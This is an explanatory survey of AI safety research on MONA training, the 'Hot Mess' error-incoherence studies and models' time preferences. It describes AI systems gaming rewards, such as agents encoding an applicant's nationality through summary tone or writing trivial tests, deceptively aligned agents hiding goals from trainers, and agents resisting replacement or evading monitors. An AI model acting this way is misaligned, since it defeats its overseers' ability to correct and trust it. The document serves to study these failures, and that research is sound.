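Deceptive alignment is the hardest case for MONA. The robot that goes to corner A so that its trainers will not change its real goal takes the steps an overseer would approve of, so MONA would reward every one of them, as ordinary training would. The camera-blocking agent was much easier to correct because it hacked openly during training, so MONA could reinforce better behavior. MONA may still help indirectly with deceptive models, because a model that is never rewarded for passing hidden messages to its later steps may be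 worse at hiding its plans from people who monitor what it writes.

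## Experiments on where the overseer's approval comes from, and what it costs

In MONA, the agent is rewarded for steps that the overseer judges useful for the rest of the task. Some ways of judging usefulness bring back multi-step reward hacking, even though the agent is still trained to optimize only one step ahead. The risk grows as the approval depends more on what actually happens after the step.

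### Six sources of approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The loan task helps distinguish them. In it, the agent can earn more reward by slanting its summary to hint at the applicant's nationality.

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves of a step if it would help them. A slanted summary is no help to someone who means to compare income with expenses, so the agent has no reason to write one. But it also gains nothing from a good step that the overseer would not know how to follow up.
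2. The overseer estimates how useful the step is, assuming that the agent will carry on, but without seeing what it does next. The agent can now win approval for plans that the overseer could recognise as good but could not carry out. MONA's main experiments used approval of this kind, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
3. The overseer consults a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on the outcome. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the slanted summary without knowing why it was worth so much.
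4. The overseer finishes the task, in a realistic simulation or in the real world, and uses the resulting reward as approval. The agent gains nothing from hacks that the overseer would never complete, but it has a reason to nudge the overseer into completing one unknowingly.
5. The agent itself finishes the task in a simulation. If the simulation is perfect, the agent has much the same incentives as in ordinary training. If it is imperfect, training at least does not reinforce hacks that rely on something the simulation leaves out.
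6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer calculates approval from the rewards exactly as ordinary training would. This is ordinary training under another name.

Better foresight in the overseer is therefore not always safer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that one-step training finds a best possible strategy if the approval for each step equals the reward that the best possible strategy could expect afterwards. They present this as proof that MONA can perform as well as any other method. But the strategy is best only by the reward the developers wrote down. In the loan task, the strategy that earns the most reward uses nationality, so an overseer who predicted the reward perfectly and approved accordingly would teach the agent to hack the reward.

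### When a frozen model finishes the task

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval comes from finishing the task. They replaced the overseer with an unchanging copy of Gemini. Each time the agent wrote a summary, the copy read it and accepted or rejected the loan. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary.

The agent cannot develop a private code with a copy that never learns, but it can learn what already sways the copy. It soon began to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the copy's decisions changed with the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the decisions changed too. Training used a one-step horizon throughout, as it had when MONA succeeded, so the short horizon alone did not prevent the hacking.

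Other proposals may share this weakness. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post announcing MONA, a member of the team described an earlier idea for making a model's written reasoning more honest. A strong model writes one step of reasoning, a weaker frozen model completes the task from there, and the strong model receives the resulting reward. The team member acknowledged that the strong model might learn to manipulate the weaker one into a multi-step hack.

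In the interview with Lindner, Filan suggested that the most dangerous overseer is one who can foresee that a step will lead to a high reward but can't see the trick behind it. For example, an AI might set up a company to pursue some target, and the overseer might correctly expect the company to hit the target without being able to work out how. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no special reason to approve of the step, and one who sees both the reward and the trick will disapprove.

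Lindner agreed that this would be a failure, and described it as the later reward leaking into the approval. But Lindner thinks such cases are rare, because it is hard to predict a result well while missing an objectionable way of getting it. This is plausible when an overseer imagines the steps one by one, but less reassuring for work that people normally delegate. A manager often has good reason to expect results from a contractor without knowing how the contractor will get them.

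### Looking several steps ahead

If the overseer's judgement is poor, developers can leave more of the planning to the agent. In a longer-horizon version of MONA, training counts the next m rewards and then adds the overseer's approval of the last action in that stretch:

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵐ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₘ + Aₜ₊ₘ₋₁

R is a reward, A is approval and γ is the discount factor. This formula numbers the steps slightly differently from the paper's, and it gives standard MONA when m is 1. When m covers the whole episode, the agent plans as far ahead as in ordinary training. For values of m in between, nearby rewards count almost fully and rewards beyond the cutoff have no direct weight.

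Later rewards can still affect an action indirectly. Suppose m is 2. The agent's first action is then reinforced partly by the reward for its second action. That reward depends on what the agent has learned to do at the second step, which training shapes partly through the reward for the third action. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict, but think it is probably milder than the effect of training the first action directly on distant rewards.

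One experiment varied the horizon from 1 step to 50 in the gridworld where an agent can block a camera with one box to push two boxes into a hole instead of one. It also added random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. As the horizon grew, agents trained with accurate approval began to hack, first from starting positions where the hack took few moves. With a long enough horizon, they learned only the hack.

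Noisy approval made agents with very short horizons fail at the task, but agents with somewhat longer horizons could make up for the overseer's mistakes. Lindner gave a range of roughly 5 to 15 steps in which agents did the task properly despite the noise. More noise raised the bottom of this range, because the agents had to work out more for themselves. The noise hardly affected the top, which depends on how many moves separate the start of the hack from its reward.

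Agents trained without any approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. In this gridworld, approval mainly helps the agents learn the task, while the short horizon mainly keeps them from hacking. In another test, the agent needed one, two or three semi-transparent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking began. Outside a gridworld, developers would not know the length of the shortest hack, so they would have to guess it cautiously.

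Farquhar and colleagues also tested only random noise, which is a relatively harmless kind of error because it rarely encourages every step of a hack. Lindner expects a consistent bias to be more dangerous. For example, an overseer who always liked to see a box beside the camera would teach the agent the first half of the hack. Lindner hopes that people will correct their biases when an agent shows them a better choice, but acknowledges that MONA could have a problem if they don't.

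Even the rule that a longer horizon earns more reward has exceptions. In one example, an agent chooses between two paths of three steps each, with rewards along these lines:

| | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts only one reward takes the better path, the upper one, by luck. An agent that counts two compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. An agent that counts all three takes the upper path. Similarly, an agent with a short horizon could take the first step of a long hack because that step happened to earn an immediate reward. The researchers looked for assumptions that would rule out such accidents and give MONA a general guarantee, but Lindner says they found none they were happy with.

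### Approval learned from examples

The gridworld's approval came from a program that could already do the task properly. No overseer of a very capable system would have such a program. In March 2026 Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on recorded moves. One estimated the probability that a move came from an episode that would end as intended, and the other estimated the probability that it came from an episode that would end in hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so a move with estimates of 60% and 10% received 0.5.

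Heath tried several versions of this method, training agents for 768 to 3,072 steps. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it pushed in a single box as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA's original agents with exact approval. It must have failed at the task the other 88% of the time.

The absence of hacking does not show that learned approval is safe, mainly because the agent had hardly learned anything. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. If a step is one move, as is usual, that is only about thirty full-length episodes. An agent that rarely manages to push one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and then push in two boxes. Its average score was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 an agent gets for wandering until time runs out.

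The comparison with 99.9% also changes both the source of the approval and the length of training. To separate their effects, someone would have to train an agent with learned approval for a million steps, or one with exact approval for 1,536. Most of Heath's results come from single runs, and the classifiers may have been too crude to teach the agent anything, good or bad. Heath acknowledges all of this but concludes that the main challenge now is making agents with learned approval more capable. That seems premature, since longer training could also bring the hacking back.

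The method itself also has a difficulty, because one of the classifiers learns from episodes labelled as hacking, so somebody has to recognise the hack first. But MONA's main attraction is that it can prevent hacks nobody has recognised.

### Giving up Move 37

MONA prevents an agent from learning strategies that its overseer does not understand, including excellent ones as well as harmful ones. The standard example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled experts and looked like a mistake, but they later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved of it.

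They consider this tradeoff reasonable when the reward is unreliable. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. But when developers can only partly specify what they want, a baffling strategy that earns high reward may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks MONA may lose less performance than the example suggests. Lee Sedol thought about AlphaGo's move at length and did not dismiss it, so a top player might have rated it fairly highly, though a strong amateur probably would not. Filan added that people can often see the point of AlphaGo's stranger opening moves if they look about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200. A better overseer or a slightly longer horizon might therefore recover much of the lost performance.

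Filan proposed training a Go program on the approval of a weaker one, about as good as a strong amateur, to measure how far the student could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea and expected the student to become much better than the overseer, because people can recognise a good move more easily than find one. Similarly, Lindner often reads excellent research proposals that Lindner would never have come up with.

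Suppose the approval for each step is the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after that step. An agent that picks the step with the highest total of immediate reward and approval is mathematically guaranteed only to do at least as well as the expert. A perfect copy of the expert would do no better than the expert. Experiments are needed to measure how much better the agent would do, which probably depends on the task. Planning over a short horizon would lose little in fields such as business and politics if Barak and Edelman are right that elaborate long-range plans gain little there.

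One commenter on the MONA post asked for a simpler comparison, in which an AI overseer does the task itself. An agent trained to please such an overseer might learn only to pick what the overseer would have picked, or to pick things that look impressive and achieve nothing. A member of the team replied that true performance rose during MONA training in both language-model tasks, so the agents had become better than the model they started from. This is good evidence that the agent outperformed the overseer in the loan task, where both began as the same model. The evidence is weaker for the coding task, because the researchers had told the agent, but not the overseer, to be bad at programming.

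Training on one step at a time saves some computation and can help an agent find good early steps sooner, but Lindner expects the work of collecting the overseer's approval to outweigh the savings in computation.

### How large a step should be

Developers using MONA have to decide how much the agent may do before the overseer judges it. Many tasks have a natural unit, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. Lindner's rule is to choose the largest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not undo. A larger step lets the agent discover better strategies but also gives it more room to deceive the overseer. Developers might let a research agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach is promising, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result.

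Choosing the limit on step length involves listing the ways an agent could do harm in a given time and testing how accurately overseers judge work of different lengths. AI assistance might help overseers judge longer steps. But for a very capable system, the safe step might be extremely short, and developers might not know how short.

A step can also be too small to be useful. For an agent that uses a computer, a member of the MONA team suggested allowing perhaps 100 clicks or similar actions per step. They also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click, because this prevents silly mistakes and should be safe. If the overseer still approved of a wrong link while the agent was booking a restaurant, the agent could go back, and the overseer would probably not repeat the mistake. The agent would be a little inefficient but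 would still book the table. Showing the overseer immediate results slightly relaxes the rule that approval must ignore consequences, and it is easiest to defend when the result is as simple as a new page.

### Ratings of single replies, and the advice for 2025

Training chatbots on ratings of single replies already works much like MONA, so researchers have a large body of evidence about the mistakes human overseers make. One such mistake is favoring flattery, a consistent bias of the kind that the gridworld experiments left out. Lindner suggests that research on such biases could show which ones would also cause trouble for MONA.

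MONA differs more from current practice when an agent works through many steps towards a result that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for such agents because it usually lowers the measured reward, and because they thought developers could still notice and correct reward hacking before it did serious damage. They recommended improving monitoring first.

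Developers may need MONA sooner than that advice suggests if they cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. Farquhar and colleagues compare training an agent against an imperfect monitor to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. They also expect monitoring and correction to become inadequate as systems grow more capable, particularly if those systems can copy themselves or resist being replaced.

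A commenter asked why companies were not already using the method if it worked so well. A team member who worked at one of those companies declined to speculate in public, but said AI companies are not so efficient that they would already have adopted every useful idea. By then the core team had moved on to other projects and hoped others would continue the work. In June 2025 Lindner suggested that developers try to build the best agent they could for a realistic task and compare different sources of approval as they did so. Lindner expected newer models to make such tests much easier.

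## Measurements of how random language models' errors are

According to money-pump arguments, agents with inconsistent preferences can be exploited, so capable systems should tend to become coherent. In a 2023 post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, now a researcher at Anthropic, conjectured instead that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour fits the pursuit of any single goal. People, for example, seem to be the most intelligent animals, but their goals change and they often sabotage their own plans. If the same is true of AI, a very capable system would be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to take over the world in pursuit of a wrong goal.

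### Ratings of intelligence and coherence

To test this, Sohl-Dickstein asked scientists for their opinions. Volunteers listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence. Six others ranked it by coherence, which the instructions described as how well an entity's behaviour fits a single, consistent set of goals. None of them knew the hypothesis. Among living things, AI models and organisations alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

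The rankings record the opinions of eleven people, so they are weak evidence about the entities themselves. Some of the intelligence rankings were odd, with only two of the five raters putting the language model GPT-3 above an oak tree. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the word differently. Commenters suggested that the raters had called things coherent when their behaviour was simple to describe. An oak tree seems coherent in this sense, but it would not pull a lever to get water when dry.

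The choice of organisations may also have produced the pattern. An organisation can become famous by being clever or by being well run. In a list of famous organisations, the less clever ones will therefore tend to be well run, even if the two qualities are unrelated in organisations generally.

Even if the conjecture is true, an incoherent system can be dangerous. One commenter pointed out that amoebas may behave far more consistently than people, but people still kill them by pouring bleach down drains. Another commenter proposed multiplying intelligence by coherence to measure general competence. In an example with invented numbers, an agent with intelligence 10 and coherence 0.9 has competence 9, while one with intelligence 100 and coherence 0.3 has competence 30. By this measure, a more intelligent agent would be less competent only if coherence fell by a larger factor than intelligence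 rose.

### Bias and variance

A team that included Sohl-Dickstein later replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same question many times and divided their error into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely the answers spread around their own average. Error incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance:

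Error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the correct answer is 0 and three models make numerical guesses:

| Guesses | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and −2, equally often | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 3, equally often | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

The third model has the largest total error, 5, but low error incoherence, because most of its error is the same each time. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

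They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. All of these date from 2025 and are well behind current models. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge
- 500 real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench, in which a model edits code and automatic tests check the result
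- questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected

The models attempted each question or problem at least 30 times. On the science questions, the researchers asked Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models for the probability that each option was correct, so that a model could express doubt instead of guessing.

If a model passes a pass-or-fail software test with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by their sum, 1 − p, gives an error incoherence of p, the pass rate. A model that passes nine times out of ten therefore scores 0.9. Across several tests, the measure is an average of the pass rates that gives most weight to the tests the model fails most often. A high score therefore means that most failures occur on tests the model can often pass.

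### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, measured in tokens, or in actions for the software problems. Error incoherence rose with length for every model and kind of task they tested. On the software problems, it rose fastest for o3-mini, which started lowest, and more slowly for o4-mini, which started higher. On the science questions, the different sizes of Qwen3 had almost the same incoherence at any given length, though the larger ones made fewer mistakes.

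For safety questions without answer options, the researchers converted each written answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. The answers generally varied more when the models reasoned for longer. In one multiple-choice example about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

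Question difficulty might explain the pattern, because harder questions could lead to both longer reasoning and more varied answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those longer and those shorter than the median. The longer attempts had much higher error incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate.

This comparison removes differences between questions but does not show that long reasoning causes varied errors. One critic suggested that, for many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a longer argument can justify almost any of them. The result would then mostly reflect the kinds of arguments that exist for each answer, rather than the models. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have to vary the length of reasoning themselves. Hägele and colleagues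 came closest by changing the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model may reason. Larger budgets slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, whereas a simple causal effect of length would have increased it. The researchers suspect that models with larger budgets are better at noticing and correcting their mistakes.

Another critic thought the main finding was obvious, since anyone makes more random mistakes on harder tasks. But difficulty can also cause consistent mistakes, for example when a model has learned a false fact and repeats it every time. On a single software test, error incoherence equals the pass rate, so it falls when the model passes less often. The finding is therefore informative about failures on long tasks, even if its cause is unclear.

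Consistent error also increased on the questions that took longer, but variance grew faster, so its share of the error rose. A developer who cares about consistent mistakes would find more of them on these questions, despite the higher error incoherence.

Small random errors accumulate unless something corrects them, which Hägele and colleagues give as a general reason to expect variance on long tasks. But consistent errors also accumulate, and in the simplest case they accumulate faster. Suppose each step adds a random error with a variance of 1 and a constant drift of 0.1. After 10 steps, the variance is 10 and the squared bias is 1, so error incoherence is 0.91. After 1,000 steps, the variance is 1,000, but the total drift is 100 and the squared bias is 10,000, so error incoherence is only 0.09. Even a slight consistent error can eventually dominate, so the trend in the measured tasks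 may not continue on much longer ones.

Other studies of reasoning have found mixed results. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam and added misleading details to some of the questions. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while the answers of models that reasoned varied more, though the misleading details reduced their accuracy just as much. This fits the finding of Hägele and colleagues. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) suggests the opposite. It measured how often a model's wrong answers agree on a set of mathematics problems, and the rate was above 0.45 with reasoning and below 0.45 without it in all eight cases. But reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong. In one test on competition problems, accuracy was 76% with reasoning and 23% without it. The errors that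 remain with reasoning may come from unusually deceptive problems, so neither study isolates the effect of reasoning for longer.

The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. For example, if a single answer has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, averaging sixteen answers reduces the variance to 0.25 and the error incoherence from 0.8 to 0.2. However, an agent cannot repeat an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, and average the results.

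### Larger models

The relation between error incoherence and model size is much less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error incoherence fell with model size on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Gemma 3 showed similar patterns, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

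The abstract reports that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical forum post, calls this selective because coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. Gemma 3, for example, became more coherent in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how the experiments are weighted, but that larger models were not consistently more coherent in their errors. The results support that last claim, but two of the three settings that Sohl-Dickstein cites are the ratings by people and an experiment with very small networks, so there is little evidence that large language models become less coherent with size.

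The formula for multiple-choice questions causes a further problem when a model names one option instead of giving probabilities, as in the runs that *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) examined. Hägele and colleagues average such answers in a way that puts nearly all the weight on the most common one. If that answer is correct, the bias almost disappears and nearly all the error counts as variance, however rare the mistakes are.

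The effect is large. Suppose a model answers a question 30 times and always gives the same wrong answer when it is wrong. The formulas in *The Hot Mess of AI* then give these scores for the main version of the measure and for an alternative based on squared error:

| Correct answers out of 30 | Main version | Squared-error version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | About 1 | 0.67 |
| 29 | About 1 | 0.97 |

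The model with 29 correct answers is by far the most reliable but has the highest error incoherence. Summing over many questions reduces this effect, because questions that a model rarely gets wrong contribute little error, but a larger model can still score as more incoherent just because it gets more answers right. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* repeated the comparison and found higher error incoherence in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest. Four other measures of inconsistency were lower in the largest model than in the smallest in every family.

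Size may still reduce consistency in agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents often fail at tasks they can sometimes complete, and that larger models are often less consistent between runs, even as calibration and robustness improve with size. This result does not depend on the formula for multiple-choice questions.

### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. They wanted to know whether a network learns the right target before it learns to move reliably towards it. The function was a four-dimensional bowl, fifty times more sharply curved in some directions than in others:

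f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here x is the current position, b is the lowest point, and A determines the shape of the bowl. The optimiser took 4,096 small steps downhill from each of 20,000 random starting points. The networks, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position, written as a string of digits. Each network then took 2,048 steps by itself from new starting points, so any mistake affected its later steps.

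Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Error incoherence also rose during a run in networks of every size. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it over many steps. If large AI systems develop in the same way, their remaining failures would come more from unreliability than from wrong goals.

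The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. The networks always chose their most likely output, so each one would take the same path again from the same starting point. The experiment therefore measured variance between starting points, whereas the language-model experiments measured it between repeated attempts. Researchers also expect wrong goals to arise when a network learns a different target that would have earned the same reward. These networks had no opportunity to do that, because all the training examples led to the correct lowest point.

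*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* adds that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein did not see a clear difference between these two causes, and argued that regularities in small systems often extend to large ones. That argument has held up well for how total error falls as models grow, but it is less convincing for how the error divides into bias and variance, since that division changed in different ways across the language models in the same study.

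### A disputed word

Many of the objections concern the word "incoherence", which in ordinary English suggests an agent that lacks stable aims or works against itself. Error incoherence does not measure this. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0, meaning perfectly coherent. A skilled poker player who bluffs at random, as good strategy requires, would score as partly incoherent if an observer counted one particular move as correct.

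One of the researchers replied to the critical post that the word "incoherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The team had not studied how often models make errors, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses "error-incoherence" for the measure, where an earlier version used "incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper, but defended the paper. The blog post now describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence".

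*Latent Coherence* (2026) uses "incoherence" in nearly the opposite sense. It checks whether models' probability estimates fit together. For example, a model might estimate a 30% chance that a project will succeed, while its separate estimates for success with and without funding imply 45%. The paper calls such a gap instability if it varies with the wording of the question, and incoherence only if it persists under every wording. A consistent mistake, which lowers error incoherence, therefore counts as incoherence in this paper.

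### Industrial accidents or takeovers

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI systems may sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. In their blog post, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. A commenter who defended the study argued that random errors might be evidence against an AI takeover. In the commenter's view, a system that is good at achieving goals but has the wrong one should fail the same way each time, because it knows which action serves its goal. A system that picked a new goal at random each time would keep undoing its own work. The commenter considered the study extremely weak evidence for this view, but still worth having.

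A high share of variance is not enough to support the inference. If squared bias is 1, raising the variance from 1 to 9 raises error incoherence from 0.5 to 0.9 but does not shrink the consistent part of the error. The critical post questions why high error incoherence should reassure anyone about a model with a variance of a thousandth and a bias of a millionth. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position, because any goal the model pursued without having been trained to would differ between copies and over time. With so little bias, consistent mistakes would be rare on the tasks measured. But the reassurance then comes mainly from the low bias, which developers could see without calculating a ratio.

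Repeating the same question also cannot reveal inconsistency between questions. The agent that presses a harmful button when its instructions are in English, but not when they are in French, makes the same mistake every time in English and none in French. Its error incoherence is therefore 0, although no single goal explains its behaviour. A strictly short-sighted agent that always presses the button also scores 0, so the measure cannot distinguish an agent with a short horizon from one whose aims change with the input.

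Deceptive systems are a harder case, and the critical post complains that the study assumes them away. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, saying that a deceptive schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which would show up as bias. This is true only if researchers measure the system while it is pursuing its own goal. While the robot is still going to corner A because its trainers can alter it, any errors it made would be accidental slips, and its error incoherence could be close to 1. A system that sabotaged a program in one run out of ten would also look random. If the program passed its test in the other nine runs, the system's error incoherence would be 0.9, the same as that of an honest system that failed by accident equally often.

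A system could also behave differently from run to run and still pursue a goal consistently within each run. The study does not test for this because it compares separate runs, and a single run in which the system steadily pursues a harmful goal might be enough to cause a disaster. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that agents chose similar kinds of actions in repeated runs but performed them in different orders. This variation makes the agents' routes unpredictable, but it does not show that they lack a goal.

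Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly chosen training goals. They divide bias into the gap between a model's average behaviour and what training rewards, and the gap between what training rewards and what developers want. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, since multiple-choice answers and software tests define success fairly well. As models become more capable, both the variance and the first gap should shrink, leaving errors that come mainly from the flawed reward. Such errors would be consistent, like those of the agent in the MONA experiments that learned to write ten copies of one trivial test. The study therefore gives developers a reason to worry relatively more about reward hacking, and its prediction of accidents applies mainly to goals that training did not reward.

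Preventing accidents requires knowing why the errors vary. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, suggests that an agent might lose track of a warning it read earlier, fail to look for information about a danger, or understand the danger and act wrongly anyway. To tell these apart, the post proposes repeating the warning just before the agent acts and, in a separate test, prompting the agent to ask for more information. Failures that persisted in both tests would suggest a problem with the agent's values. The post predicts that few would persist, and that forgotten warnings cause most of the variation on long tasks. If so, more training in good values would prevent few of these accidents, and developers would do better to make agents remember warnings and check for dangers before acting.

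## Observations of language models across questions and long tasks

Repeating a question shows whether a model's mistakes vary between attempts, but not whether the model gives any weight to the future. To find out, researchers have asked models to choose between rewards now and rewards later, and have observed them on long tasks. The fullest record comes from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents wrote to one another while attacking another company together.

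### Choosing between sooner and later rewards

The usual questionnaire comes from behavioural economics. It offers a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, and according to *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), it separates a preference about time from effort, attention and planning. The value of each option is its reward multiplied by a weight for the delay:

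V = λ(t) × r

Here r is the reward, t is the delay and λ(t) is the weight. Suppose a model prefers $100 now to $120 in a year, but prefers $150 in a year to $100 now. Its weight for a one-year delay must then lie between 100/150 and 100/120 (about 0.67 and 0.83). Asking about many sums and delays gives a curve of weight against delay.

Perez and colleagues asked Anthropic's models questions of this kind in 2022. Larger models tended to choose the later reward more often, and so did models with more training on human ratings. The same models also became more likely to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, which the proposed "dumb decision theory" would forbid.

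Training on ratings of single replies is myopic, but it probably made the answers more patient because people rate patient answers more highly. A model gives up nothing by choosing the later reward, since nobody pays it either sum. Even a model that optimized only for approval of its present reply would learn to recommend waiting. The 2022 results therefore show how models had learned to answer questions about delay, and are weak evidence that they would give up anything themselves.

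Researchers still use these questions. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) counts an answer as myopic if the letter the model finally chooses matches the option labelled myopic. This makes scoring easy, but a model that chooses that option because of an arithmetic error scores the same as an impatient one.

Other studies have fitted curves to models' answers. People's choices often follow a hyperbolic curve instead of the constant discount factor used in reinforcement learning:

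U = x / (1 + kd)

*LLM economicus?* (2024) used a formula for U, the present value of a sum x after a delay d, in which k sets how steeply the value falls. It found that every language model it tested discounted later money more steeply than people do, for sums up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, and the fit was better for larger models. Larger models also chose more consistently between pairs of outcomes in general, with fewer of the circular preferences that a money pump exploits.

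An agent with a hyperbolic discount curve can reverse its plans, as can an agent with a moving cutoff. Suppose k is 0.1 per month. A payment of $1,300 in four months is worth $929 today, so the agent would take $1,000 now instead. If both payments are two years further away, the $1,300 is worth $342 today and the $1,000 is worth $294, so the agent plans to wait for the $1,300. When the $1,000 becomes available, the agent takes it. Such an agent might plan to hide its goal to get a distant reward, then reveal the goal for a small immediate one.

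*Utility Engineering* concludes from the hyperbolic fit that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the curve partly supports this. With k at 0.1 per month, a reward five years away keeps 14% of its value, whereas it would keep only 0.3% under a constant discount factor that matched the curve over the first month. But the conclusion also depends on k. If k were 10, the same reward would keep less than 0.2% of its value under a hyperbolic curve.

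Tests of newer models have not confirmed the regular pattern. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models choices such as $30 soon or about $55 later. A consistent chooser would wait more often as the extra payment grew and less often as the delay lengthened. Most models, including several with a reasoning mode, did not do this. The study used the same neutral wording throughout, so changes in wording cannot explain these results.

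Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' answers about cultural values were highly unstable when the questions were presented in different ways. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* therefore says that researchers should not only fit a discount curve but also check that it stays the same across contexts. If it changes, a developer has no single discount factor from which to calculate how large a prize would tempt the model to deceive.

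Even if a model discounts money consistently, it might not discount the rewards that matter for safety in the same way. A model could discount dollars as people do because it learned from human writing, and still ignore everything after its current episode. A deceptive model could give impatient answers because they look safe. A better test would give the model a real choice between its own reward now and later, as Krueger and colleagues did with very simple agents.

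### How long a task models can finish

Measurements of long tasks at least depend on what models do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known one, the task-completion time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying experts to attempt it. They then fit a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the length of the task. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

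p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of finishing a 10-hour task and a 20% chance of finishing a 160-hour one.

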